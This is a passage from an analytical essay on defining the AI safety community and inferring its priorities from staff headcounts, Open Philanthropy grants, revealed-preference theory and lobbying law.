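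Definitions can also change the community they describe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline influence what its researchers read, whom they work with and which experts the public hears from. If AI safety has a reputation as a technical field, policy lawyers may look for work elsewhere, and the community may actually become more technical as a result. A survey could detect that change only if it included policy lawyers to begin with.

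### The same headcount under different rules

The choice of rule can greatly change a real headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post by Stephen McAleese, lists more than 100 organisations and research groups and estimates how many people each had working on AI safety. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who work half-time make one. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2025 he estimated about 600 and 500.

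For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn, the organisation's output and the people associated with it. He called the final number "an intuitive guess based on this information". For the AI companies, he also used their research agendas and publications, and tried to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

His totals are slightly inconsistent. The technical table adds up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without three groups that had closed, but the total printed beneath it is still 645. That figure comes from an earlier version that listed one organisation twice. The non-technical table adds up to 489 FTEs at 45 organisations, while his summary gives 500 at 49. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the individual estimates.

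Technical work makes up about 55 per cent of the total, with 604 active FTEs compared with 489 for non-technical work. The organisations he labels as advocacy, which include PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, have 79 FTEs, or about 7 per cent. His tables have no closer figure for outreach, though some groups under other labels probably do outreach as well.

The next table recalculates the technical share from McAleese's figures under different rules. The first six rows change who counts as a member. The last two keep his estimates but change how some of the work is classified or whether it is included.

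| Rule | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in both tables | 604 | 489 | 55% |
| Only people in the technical table | 604 | 0 | 100% |
| Organisations in the technical table, with all their safety staff | 604 | 70 | 90% |
| No government bodies | 553 | 404 | 58% |
| No groups concerned mainly with present harms | 604 | 459 | 57% |
| Neither government bodies nor present-harm groups | 553 | 374 | 60% |
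| Evaluation groups moved to the non-technical side | 504 | 589 | 46% |
| Three field-building organisations left out | 556 | 489 | 53% |

The 100 per cent in the second row is circular, and the third row is partly so. The third row counts everyone who works on safety at any organisation that does technical work, including policy staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. But it still leaves out every organisation that does only governance or advocacy, so the rule largely determines the result in advance.

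Leaving out government bodies removes the British institute, its American counterpart, the European AI Office and one person at ARIA, a British research agency. Two Chinese organisations might also count as government bodies, and leaving them out too would make the share about 59 per cent. In the tables, the government bodies have more non-technical than technical staff, mainly because the European AI Office has 50 non-technical FTEs.

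The table removes the two groups most clearly concerned with present harms, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which have 15 FTEs each. Other groups do a mix of work. A reader who worked at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs in the table, thought perhaps only a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. Counting only a quarter of its staff would raise the share from 57 to 58 per cent. Technical research is harder to divide this way because much of it applies both to present harms and to those from very advanced AI.

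Reclassifying evaluations makes the largest change after the two technical-only rules. McAleese put METR, Apollo Research (another AI testing organisation) and the technical staff of the British institute in the technical table, with 100 FTEs between them. If their work counts as policy work instead, technical staff become a minority. Moving all of them probably goes too far, but the 55 per cent technical majority depends heavily on how they are classified. McAleese also counts the 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety as technical, although these organisations mostly train or house researchers and some of their staff may be doing field-building.

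### Doubts about the estimates

Several readers doubted McAleese's estimates of 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were so low, and another thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese accepted that he might have underestimated the numbers at these companies, and noted that his method missed people who worked on safety only some of the time.

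A later count supports these doubts. For a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), Parmy Olson asked AI companies how many safety staff they had. When they refused to say, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but gave no other figures.

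The two counts differ in scope, since Glass.ai included temporary safety fellows and people who worked on security or tried to keep chatbots from damaging users' mental health. Its count also came later, and the companies were growing quickly. If all 373 were technical staff and replaced McAleese's 85, the technical share of the whole community would rise to about 65 per cent. That is probably too high for his definition, because some of the 373 may have worked on policy or on problems he meant to leave out. But it shows that uncertainty about a few companies affects this share more than the choice between most of the membership rules in the table.

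There may be a more general undercount too. One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had gone up since his 2022 post, as if he kept finding people he had missed. If that pattern continued, the reader suggested, the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current estimate. McAleese called this a good observation but gave two other possible reasons for the increase. He had included more organisations, and he had changed how he estimated past staff numbers. He had previously assumed that an organisation grew steadily from one person, but now assumed that it had its present staff from the year it was founded.

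An undercount changes the technical share only if it misses technical and governance staff in different proportions. If only technical staff were undercounted, and their true number were 50 to 100 per cent higher, their share would be between 65 and 71 per cent. If governance staff were undercounted in the same proportion, the share would stay at 55 per cent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. A reader at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that McAleese had counted people at organisations known for AI safety, and so missed academics who did the same work under another name. McAleese agreed. Policy staff at ministries and general think tanks could be missing for the same reason.

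### What the tables do with MIRI

McAleese lists MIRI twice. The technical table lists it as an organisation founded in 2000 and closed in 2024, with 10 FTEs working on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how a rational agent should behave. The non-technical table lists it as an advocacy organisation founded in 2024, with 5 FTEs. In fact, MIRI stayed open in 2024 and changed its work, for reasons related to its view of the technical research.

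Together, the two tables show most of what happened. If MIRI still had its 10 technical FTEs and no advocacy staff, the technical share of the community would be about 56 per cent instead of 55. The difference is small because MIRI is small, but it does reflect MIRI's shift from technical work towards advocacy. The tables don't show whether the other five people left the field, joined another organisation or dropped out of an estimate that was already rough.

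To someone who used only the technical table, MIRI would seem to have closed in 2024, like Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which really did shut down that year. The remaining organisations would all still be technical, so MIRI's decision to give up technical research would not change the community's apparent priorities. If every other technical organisation followed MIRI one at a time, the technical share would stay at 100 per cent until the last of them left.

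When an organisation gives up one kind of work for another, the switch is unusually good evidence about its priorities. Most people and organisations keep doing what they already know how to do, which may be weak evidence of what they now think is important. A definition that counts only technical work keeps organisations that stayed in it out of habit, but excludes those that left because they changed their minds.

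The rule also misses growth outside technical research. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance among their interests, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Some may have adopted a fashionable label for work they were already doing, and many may have no connection with the community. But counting only technical researchers would exclude all of them, including any who do belong.

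### Other circular rules

Membership rules that don't mention research can be circular too. Suppose the community is defined as the people and organisations that Open Philanthropy funds. If Open Philanthropy then doubled its governance grants, more governance organisations would count as members, and the community would seem more interested in governance even though only the funder's priorities had changed. The grants would still be good evidence of Open Philanthropy's own priorities. To learn about the community from them, a researcher would need a list of members from another source, and could then check how many of them Open Philanthropy funded and for what.

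Other definitions can be circular in the same way. If members are people who have taken advice from 80,000 Hours, that advice partly determines which careers they choose. If they are people in Tegmark's Camp B, who oppose a race to superintelligence, we learn little by finding that they want binding rules. A critic who looked for members only at protests could conclude that the community cares mostly about outreach, because everyone the critic counted was doing outreach.

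A definition is circular only for the questions it settles in advance. Defining members as people who fear an existential catastrophe settles whether members fear one, but not whether they work on technical research or governance. A definition that includes only technical researchers is useless for comparing technical work with governance, but it still works for finding out whether those researchers prefer interpretability to other subjects.

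### Three remedies

One way to avoid the circularity is to choose members by something other than the kind of work they do, such as a shared fear of catastrophe, the aim of reducing harm, or whether they call themselves members. A researcher would then decide who belonged before finding out what they worked on. In his 2022 count, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk and included governance, so his definition didn't determine how much of the work was governance.

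The type of work can still affect who is counted under such a rule, because somebody has to decide where to look for members, and every forum, conference or employer attracts some kinds of worker more than others. McAleese thanked Ryan Kidd of MATS, the training programme, for sharing data on organisations. Kidd was a sensible source, but people who run a largely technical programme might know technical groups better than campaigners. McAleese's long table of non-technical organisations suggests that any such bias was limited, though it can't show which organisations are missing. Surveying people about their concerns first and their work afterwards would be better, if researchers could find a fair sample.

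Another remedy is to report several definitions side by side, as the table above does, to show which disagreements matter. Removing government bodies or present-harm groups leaves the technical share between 55 and 60 per cent, so people can discuss the overall balance without first agreeing on whether to include those groups. They do need to agree on how to classify evaluations. But all the rows depend on the same underlying estimates, so if McAleese missed 300 engineers at AI companies, every row is wrong in the same direction. With a long list of definitions, people may also be tempted to quote whichever row they like best or to average the rows, which would be meaningless when one of them is circular.

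The third remedy is to choose a group at one date and follow it wherever it goes. MIRI would stay in such a group after 2024, and its change of work would be counted. This is the best of the three for finding out whether priorities have shifted, because newcomers and departures can't be mistaken for people changing their minds. But it leaves out newcomers, who are a large part of a young field. The result also depends on who was in the original group, since a group made up only of technical researchers could move away from technical work but hardly towards it. And when an organisation closes, as the Future of Humanity Institute did, somebody has to trace its former staff individually.

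McAleese's two headcounts show why it matters to keep the group fixed. The technical share is 75 per cent in the 2022 count and about 55 per cent in the 2025 count, but almost all of this decline disappears when the 2025 list is used for both years. That list is much longer, and it includes organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society that existed in 2022 but were not named in the earlier list. In the 2025 tables, the entries for organisations founded by 2022, including those that later closed, add up to 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs, which makes the technical share in 2022 about 57 per cent.

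This calculation also has a serious flaw, because it assumes that each organisation had as many staff in 2022 as in 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, has 40 FTEs in the newer table but only 10 in the older one. McAleese made the same assumption in his graphs and conceded to a reader that it had made his figure for 2015 too high. The true decline could therefore be anywhere from very small to quite large. Measuring it would require staff numbers for the same organisations in both years, estimated in the same way.

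### When a field can be defined by its subject

A good reply to the charge of circularity is that fields are usually defined by what they study. Cardiology is defined as the study of the heart, and nobody calls that circular. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "field" to mean a recognisable community of researchers who inquire into a subject. Anyone may use "AI safety" as the name of a technical subject, and the people who study that subject are then the field.

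The reply holds for many purposes, such as counting the researchers in a technical field, measuring how fast their number is growing, or comparing the attention they give to different problems. McAleese estimates that technical FTEs grew by about 21 per cent a year, and leaving out lobbyists is not a flaw in that estimate. A university that wants to hire an alignment researcher, or a student looking for a supervisor, also needs a definition by subject.

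Defining the community by research area becomes circular when someone uses the definition to show that the field has neglected something outside it. Complaining that cardiologists neglect the kidneys would be odd. Such a complaint has to be about a wider group, such as doctors, hospitals or medical research funders, who could have given the kidneys more attention and chose not to. Similarly, a claim that technical work comes first in AI safety has to be about a group whose members could have done governance or outreach and still counted as members.

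People often use a narrow definition of the community for the evidence and a wide one for the conclusion. They observe that alignment researchers do alignment research, and conclude that everyone worried about AI has neglected politics. Either definition is acceptable on its own, but the evidence is about one group and the conclusion is about another. It can still make sense to advise some alignment researchers to move into policy, just as a country with too many heart specialists might encourage some of them to retrain. Whether that is good advice depends on where they would do the most good, which can't be determined just by counting the people in each field.

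## What can actions reveal about a group's priorities?

Even if everyone agreed on who belonged to the AI safety community and what each member worked on, we couldn't conclude that members thought the most common kind of work was the most important. They might do it because they had trained for it, because somebody would pay for it, or because the law made the alternatives difficult. Economists have long studied when an action shows what someone prefers, and their answers apply to grants and careers as well as purchases.

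In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone. Economists had once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them, which nobody could measure accurately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Samuelson wanted to "start anew" without referring to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, and Samuelson may have changed his mind, but economists still infer preferences from choices and call this approach revealed preference.

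A choice can reveal a preference only among options the chooser could have had. Someone who buys apples at a stall that also sells pears at the same price seems to prefer apples to pears. If the stall has no pears, the purchase shows only that the shopper would rather have apples than keep the money.

Choices also have to be consistent. The weak axiom of revealed preference states that someone who chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y over X when both are available again. Suppose a donor with one grant to give picks a research lab over a campaign group. The next year both apply again, along with a think tank. The donor can pick the lab or the think tank without breaking the axiom. If the donor picks the campaign group, no single fixed ranking explains both decisions. In practice, the two applications are seldom the same from year to year, since the lab may have found other funding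 or the campaign group may have hired a better director.

### Choices depend on beliefs

People can break the weak axiom for good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. The visitor has now chosen going home over tea, reversing the first choice, because the offer of cocaine changed what the visitor believes about the friend, and so about what staying for tea would involve. Similarly, a donor might pay for a campaign group's leaflets when that is all the group proposes, but refuse to pay for the same leaflets after learning that the group also wants to harass researchers at home.

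The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the usual rules of consistent choice because a list of options can itself carry information. Manners can also make choices look inconsistent. A polite guest may refuse the last apple in the bowl but take an apple when there is also an orange. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory treats consistency as a property of the choices themselves, without reference to motive. In either case, an observer who ignored the motive would wrongly conclude that the person had no stable preferences.

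The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks economists should give up the term "revealed preference" because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Students choose a degree partly because of what they expect it to lead to, so two students who want the same career may enrol in different courses. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) argues that economists were right to want testable theories but wrong to think this required them to avoid unobservable mental states.

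*Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* shows how knowing what a person believes can help an observer infer preferences from puzzling behaviour. After six heads in a row, a person arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, the person wants the reverse. An observer who knows that the person expects the coin to change sides can infer that they prefer blueberries. But if the person just enjoys betting on changes, the observer can't infer from the same choices which fruit they prefer.

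Two funders who both want, above all, to prevent human extinction could make different grants because they disagree about what works. One might pay for advocacy because it believes governments will act in time if somebody explains the danger. The other might pay for technical research because it believes governments will do too little whatever anyone tells them. Funders with different goals can also pay for the same research, as when one is a company that wants a better reputation and the other is a donor who fears extinction.

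An observer can use a funder's choices to tell which kind of work it currently puts first, even though those choices depend partly on its beliefs. Guala describes preferences as "belief-dependent dispositions". In this sense, a funder prefers technical research if it would choose that research given what it now believes. But the observer can't infer that the funder cares less about democracy or public opinion, because the funder may just think that campaigns fail.

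### A funder with $10 million

A funder with $10 million to spend might receive $8 million of good technical proposals and $2 million of good advocacy proposals, and fund them all. It never had to choose between the two, so an outsider who sees only the grants would be wrong to conclude that it values technical work four times as much. The 80/20 split reflects what people proposed. The grants do show that the funder would rather support these proposals than keep its money.

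Now suppose the same proposals arrive but the budget is only $6 million. The funder has to turn some down, and its choices begin to show how it ranks them.

| Budget | Funder's approach | Technical | Advocacy | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Any of the three below | $8 million | $2 million | 80% |
| $6 million | Ranks advocacy first | $4 million | $2 million | 67% |
| $6 million | Ranks technical work first | $6 million | Nothing | 100% |
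| $6 million | Cuts both in proportion | $4.8 million | $1.2 million | 80% |

Even the funder that ranks advocacy first gives technical work twice as much money, because it has run out of good advocacy proposals. Its cuts show its priorities, since it cut only technical work. The funder that cuts both in proportion keeps the original 80/20 split, but this time the split is evidence of its priorities, because it could have protected either kind of work and chose not to.

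The example assumes that proposals arrive independently of the funder's preferences, but real applicants guess what a funder wants. If campaigners think it dislikes advocacy, they may not apply, and the lack of proposals will then partly reflect the funder's ranking. The funder also decides which proposals count as good. It could demand strong evidence from campaigners while funding speculative research, and then sincerely report that it had funded every good advocacy proposal it received. A funder that wanted more advocacy could look for people to start new organisations, though it would need staff for this, and Open Philanthropy has been short of grantmakers.

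To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to know which proposals the funder rejected and why. A list of successful grants has neither.

### Costs, lobbying law and skill

Spending and headcount can give different pictures of a funder's priorities because some work costs more per person. Suppose a lab needs $300,000 a year for each of ten engineers, including computing costs, and a campaign needs $100,000 for each of ten organisers. A funder that pays for both gives 75 per cent of its money to the lab, but supports the same number of people at each. The campaign could easily become more expensive than the lab if it bought television advertising. Neither measure is correct in general, and either can misrepresent a funder's priorities.

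American tax law also limits what many non-profits can do. Most of the well-known ones are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. In *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a report for the US Congress, Chung (2025) explains that these charities may not take part in election campaigns at all, and that lobbying can't be a substantial part of their activities. Most can choose fixed limits on lobbying spending instead of this vague standard. According to *Measuring lobbying activity*, guidance from the US tax authority (the IRS), the limit starts at 20 per cent of a charity's spending and the percentage falls in steps for larger charities, with a ceiling of $1 million a year.

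Under these rules, a charity that spends $10 million a year could spend up to $650,000 (6.5 per cent) on lobbying. No more than $162,500 of that could go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it normally spends more than one and a half times the limit. Fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities have chosen the fixed limits, according to research that Chung cites. The rest have no set percentage to go by, which may lead cautious ones to lobby less than they could.

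Private foundations face stricter rules. They generally pay a 20 per cent tax on any lobbying expenditure, and a further 100 per cent if they don't correct it in time. Social welfare organisations, which are non-profits under section 501(c)(4), may lobby as much as they like, but their donors generally can't deduct their gifts. So a foundation might think lobbying was the best use of its money and still spend nothing on it.

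The law explains less about governance and outreach as a whole. Charities can publish non-partisan research, testify when a legislature officially asks them to, and contact government agencies about matters other than legislation. They can also discuss broad social issues without mentioning a particular bill, although an article that urges readers to respond to a general policy position can count as lobbying. In the comments on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, one reader pointed out that MIRI and Palisade, another AI safety group, do advocacy as 501(c)(3) charities. The post's writer agreed that the difference between research and advocacy mattered more than legal status, but thought legal status still helped predict who else would fund a group.

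Whether tax law can explain low spending on lobbying therefore depends on who is spending the money. A $10 million charity that has chosen the fixed limits and spends $640,000 on lobbying is close to the maximum, so it may well want to do more. If it spends only $50,000, it must have some other reason for not spending more. Individual donors can give to 501(c)(4) groups if they are willing to lose the tax deduction, and in one forum discussion, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were both looking for money. Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company with several affiliated tax-exempt non-profits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so anyone who explains its grants by tax law needs to know which body paid for them.

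Skill affects careers much as the supply of proposals affects grants. Suppose an engineer thinks an hour of good governance work is worth two hours of good technical work, but is five times as productive at technical work. The engineer can do more good by staying in technical research, despite ranking governance higher. Donations are better evidence of the engineer's ranking, because what a donation achieves doesn't depend on the donor's skills. The commenter who worked on technical safety but gave almost all his donations to governance may have reasoned like this.

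### Total and marginal spending

A funder's total spending is the result of many decisions, some of them years old, while its marginal spending is what it does with the next dollar. The two can be concentrated in different areas even if the funder is consistent. For example, it might believe that technical research matters most overall but have already paid for most of the good projects, so that the next million dollars would do more good in advocacy. Its total spending would still be mostly technical for years after all its new money had started going to advocacy.

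A donor's grants can also depend on what other donors fund. If a large foundation already pays for technical research, a smaller donor who thinks that research is the most important work may give to advocacy instead, because the research will happen anyway. The smaller donor's grants then reflect its judgement about what others have neglected. If the foundation withdrew, the same donor might switch to research without changing its view of which work matters most.

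People who say that the community "prioritises" technical work could mean that its members consider that work more important overall, or that they would put the next dollar or recruit there. Total spending and headcount are weak evidence for the second claim. Arguments that the community should shift towards governance are usually about what to do next, so recent decisions matter more to them than the past decade's spending.

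### Can a community have preferences?

So far this section has considered choices by one person or one funder, but the AI safety community includes many people making choices, and a few donors decide most of its grants. If one donor gave $90 million to technical research and 900 other members each gave $10,000 to advocacy, technical research would receive 91 per cent of the money, even though all but one of the donors chose advocacy. The community's top priority would then depend on whether one counts dollars or people.

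The philosopher Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls a summary of this sort an aggregate attitude. It depends on the rule for combining individual attitudes, and he thinks it a mistake to look for a group's aggregate attitude independently of any such rule. Even with a rule, the result may be incoherent. Suppose the community consists of three equal groups with the following rankings:

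- technical work, then governance, then outreach
- governance, then outreach, then technical work
- outreach, then technical work, then governance.

Two-thirds of the members prefer technical work to governance, two-thirds prefer governance to outreach, and two-thirds prefer outreach to technical work. So even though every member has a clear first priority, there is no kind of work that a majority prefers to both of the others.

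List distinguishes aggregate attitudes from common attitudes, which every member holds and knows the others hold. Members can be wrong about what the others think. Students at American universities, for example, have believed that other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they themselves were, and this belief may have kept the drinking going. Something similar could happen in AI safety if people who privately favoured governance went into technical research because they thought everyone else respected it more. A headcount would then suggest a preference for technical research that few members had, though an anonymous survey might reveal the mistake.

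Some groups may have preferences in a stronger sense. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit argue that group agents exist over and above the individuals who compose them. List defines a group agent as a group that has goals, beliefs about its surroundings, and the ability to act on those goals in line with those beliefs. Companies, courts and campaigning organisations can qualify, unlike the people who happen to be in Times Square at a particular moment, because they have boards, rules and other ways to reach decisions.

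Part of the case for real group agents comes from what happens when a committee votes. Suppose three board members consider whether a dangerous AI is coming soon and whether governments could prevent the harm:

| Board member | Danger is near | Governments can prevent harm | Both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

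Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both claims separately and rejects them together. If the board wants a coherent policy, it can keep the first two majority verdicts and infer that both claims are true. It would then act on a view that two of its three members reject. List and Pettit conclude that we can't in general infer a group's attitudes from its members' attitudes on the same question. Moen accepts that individual judgements can combine inconsistently, but disputes that this makes the group an agent in its own right.

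This disagreement matters little in practice for organisations such as MIRI and Open Philanthropy. Even someone who thinks that only individuals have minds can look for a consistent pattern in the decisions leaders make on an organisation's behalf. The wider community is a harder case. It has shared forums and funders, and many of its organisations support some of the same policies, which was Ngo's reason for grouping them together. But it has no board or common budget, and nobody can commit it to a plan. List puts the burden of proof on those who say that a group is an agent, and shared concerns alone don't meet it. The community's pattern of work could easily result from many people reacting to one another, without any collective decision.

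Even if the community were a group agent, its members' specialisations would be weak evidence of how it ranks its priorities. List notes that members of a group agent may each be committed only to their own part of its plan. A hospital usually employs more nurses than surgeons, but that doesn't mean it considers surgery unimportant. Similarly, an interpretability researcher may think outreach is more urgent but leave it to people who are better at it. In a community without a common plan, though, everyone can assume that others are doing the outreach, and it can go undone even if nobody ranks it last.

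### Stronger and weaker evidence

The list below is in rough order, starting with the evidence that usually leaves the fewest alternative explanations. A well-documented decision about one grant can still be more informative than a large, unexplained cut.

1. **Cuts under a tighter budget.** An organisation that can't afford everything has to give up something it could have kept, so an observer learns what it protected and what it let go. The cut is less informative if the organisation dropped a project only because it was failing or because a key employee had left.
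2. **Costly changes of course.** An organisation that abandons its expertise and much of its reputation to start a different kind of work, as MIRI did, probably has strong reasons. The change may come from a new belief about what can succeed, with the organisation's goals staying the same.
3. **Marginal decisions.** The latest grant, hire or career move shows where someone thought the next dollar or hour would do most good. These decisions are often cheap to reverse, they depend on what other people already fund, and outsiders seldom know what the alternatives were.
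4. **Total shares of money or staff.** Totals describe what the community does, but they combine its priorities with costs, legal limits, available skills and old commitments. A change in the totals is more useful than a single year's figure, provided the list of members stays the same.
5. **Public statements.** Talk is cheap, and List points out that people may misrepresent their attitudes when they have something to gain. But statements are often the only evidence of what people believed when they acted, and without those beliefs it is easy to misread everything higher on the list.

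## What do the funders' grants show?

Open Philanthropy seems to have cut most of its technical research grants by about 80 per cent between 2022 and 2024. That would be surprising if the community puts technical work first. The figure comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a LessWrong post from late 2024, and depends heavily on how the post's writer sorted the grants.

The writer spent a few hours categorizing grants from Open Philanthropy's public database. They took the grants listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", excluded those for policy, and sorted the rest into groups such as evaluations, interpretability and field-building. They usually categorized a grant by its name alone, and warned that there were definitely errors.

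By this count, Open Philanthropy had given $28 million to technical AI safety so far in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) received 68 per cent of it, mostly through one call for proposals. Excluding evaluations, technical grants fell 83 per cent in two years, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The projection seems to be based on spending continuing at the same rate for the last two months of the year.

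### What counts as a technical grant?

About $19 million of the $28 million in technical grants for 2024 went to evaluations, which can serve either research or policy. Counting evaluations as governance would reduce the technical total to about $9 million.

Counting evaluations as technical also changes the trend. The projected total for 2024 becomes about $34 million, a fall of about 46 per cent from 2022 if Open Philanthropy funded no evaluations that year. Any evaluation grants in 2022 would make the fall larger, though probably still smaller than 83 per cent.

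The writer also divided technical grants into "direct" work, which tries to make AI systems safer today, and "investment", which might help later. The writer counted evaluations and field-building as investment, and together these received most of the money. The writer concluded that very few grants went directly towards making AI systems aligned or controllable, and worried that evaluations would show exactly when dangerous systems appeared without stopping anyone from building them.

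One commenter, who called the grants "our" grantmaking, agreed with most of the analysis but disputed this conclusion, arguing that evaluations may persuade companies to spend more on safeguards by showing people what a model can do and how quickly models are improving. The commenter added that the website did not yet list every grant approved in 2024, so the $28 million was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with earlier years. Another reader noted that the writer had left out Open Philanthropy's separate budget for "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which funded much of its technical field-building.

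The underestimate may have been more than modest. Open Philanthropy has since said it spent about $50 million on technical safety in 2024. If $19 million of that still went to evaluations, other technical work could have received as much as $31 million, or half the 2022 figure. This is only a rough check, because the two totals may not cover the same grants. Grants for technical work other than evaluations probably fell, but perhaps by much less than the analysis suggests.

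### Grants since 2015

A genealogy of AI safety research that a LessWrong user published in 2026 covers a longer period, listing 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. The compiler cautions that the number of events listed for each year partly reflects how thoroughly they searched that year, and that any explanation of why the field changed is open to dispute. They also warn against adding together different kinds of funding figures. For example, Open Philanthropy's giving comes to about $304.5 million in annual totals and $176.8 million in individually listed grants, but the two figures overlap.

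The table compares the dataset with the 2024 analysis. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash means the source gives no figure for that year.

| Year | Technical grants without evaluations (2024 analysis) | Open Philanthropy's annual total (dataset) | Governance grants (dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 1.2 | – |
| 2016 | – | 6.6 | – |
| 2017 | – | 43.2 | – |
| 2018 | – | – | 0.4 |
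| 2020 | – | – | 1.5 |
| 2021 | – | 81.7 | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 62.1 | – | 10.3 |
| 2023 | 43.4 | 46 | 18.4 |
| 2024 | 10.8 (projected) | 28 | – |

Most of the jump in 2017 comes from one $30 million grant to OpenAI for general support. Without it, the total for that year would be about $13 million. The dataset describes these totals as technical safety funding, but Open Philanthropy guessed that between 35 and 90 per cent of the OpenAI grant had effectively supported governance, in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a post from around the end of 2020. On that basis, between $10.5 million and $27 million of the technical money in 2017 was governance money.

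Open Philanthropy used only three bands for these estimates: under 35 per cent, 35 to 90 per cent, and over 90 per cent. Its grants to 80,000 Hours, for example, were in the lowest band. Open Philanthropy said the estimates played no official role in its budget, but they show that even the funder couldn't divide some of its largest grants neatly by type of work.

The largest governance grant of that period was much easier to classify. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and put the grant in the top band for governance. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's entire 2017 total in the dataset, although spread evenly it would come to only $11 million a year.

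Governance funding rose steadily from 2020 to 2023, which is better evidence of growth than comparing 2023 with 2018 or 2019. Funding was very low in 2018, and 2019 included one huge grant, to CSET, so neither comparison is a good guide to the funder's interest in governance. The dataset's compiler writes that governance funding grew about 46-fold between 2018 and 2023, but the series leaves out 2019. If 2019 is the starting year and the CSET grant is included, funding fell by two-thirds by 2023.

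The two sources also give different peak years for technical funding, 2022 in the 2024 analysis and 2021 in the dataset. This is probably because they count different things. The analysis excluded policy grants, while the dataset's compiler used a figure for mixed technical grants in years when one was available and Open Philanthropy's full AI total in other years. The 2021 figure may therefore include governance and field-building. The compiler also notes that the 2024 figure was counted differently from those for 2015 to 2023. Both sources show much lower funding in 2024 than at the peak.

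Their figures for 2023 are harder to reconcile. The analysis gives $43.4 million for technical work other than evaluations, whereas the dataset lists $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance, a total of $43 million. The totals may be close by coincidence, or the analysis may have counted some grants as technical that the dataset counts as governance. In the dataset, technical work makes up 57 per cent of the $43 million, close to its 55 per cent share of McAleese's 2025 headcount.

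Field-building is a larger category than either technical research or policy. It accounts for $326.1 million, or 43 per cent, of the $763.6 million in individual grants that the dataset lists from all funders. This includes the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, which the compiler recorded at £100 million, or about $125 million. Someone else might have filed the taskforce under evaluations, since the institute tests AI models. Without it, field-building would still total about $200 million. Because field-building supports both technical research and policy, anyone comparing the two has to decide how to divide this money or leave it out.

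Funding totals can change for reasons unrelated to priorities, as happened with the FTX Future Fund. Between February and August 2022, the fund made named AI safety grants worth $18.7 million, and its overall AI safety spending may have been about $32 million. One grant of $6.6 million went to Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to give money back. FTX's bankruptcy therefore caused part of the fall in AI safety funding after the collapse.

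### Too few grantmakers or too few good projects?

Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical grants at Open Philanthropy, gave his own explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum for the low technical spending. He was replying to a writer who thought the funder had offered "surprisingly little" support for technical safety and seemed keener on policy and on recruiting people to the field. Favaloro agreed that technical grantmaking had been too limited over the previous year or two. He said Open Philanthropy had too few people to investigate grants and had struggled to hire more with technical knowledge. He added that it had looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund.

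If good projects were scarce, the low spending is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted. If Open Philanthropy lacked grantmakers, it may have left good projects unfunded without ranking them below anything else. But it also chose which staff to recruit. One commenter suspected that it could have done more if its leaders had made technical safety a major priority, and noted that it seemed to have had more success hiring for community-building. The commenter also thought conflicts of interest might have ruled out some technical grants.

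Another reader complained that hundreds of people were going through AI safety training and then finding little money for their work. This doesn't necessarily contradict Favaloro, since a promising graduate may not have a project or an organisation that a funder can support. But it suggests that the supply of good projects depended partly on funders' earlier decisions, since they paid for the training but less often for the jobs that were supposed to follow.

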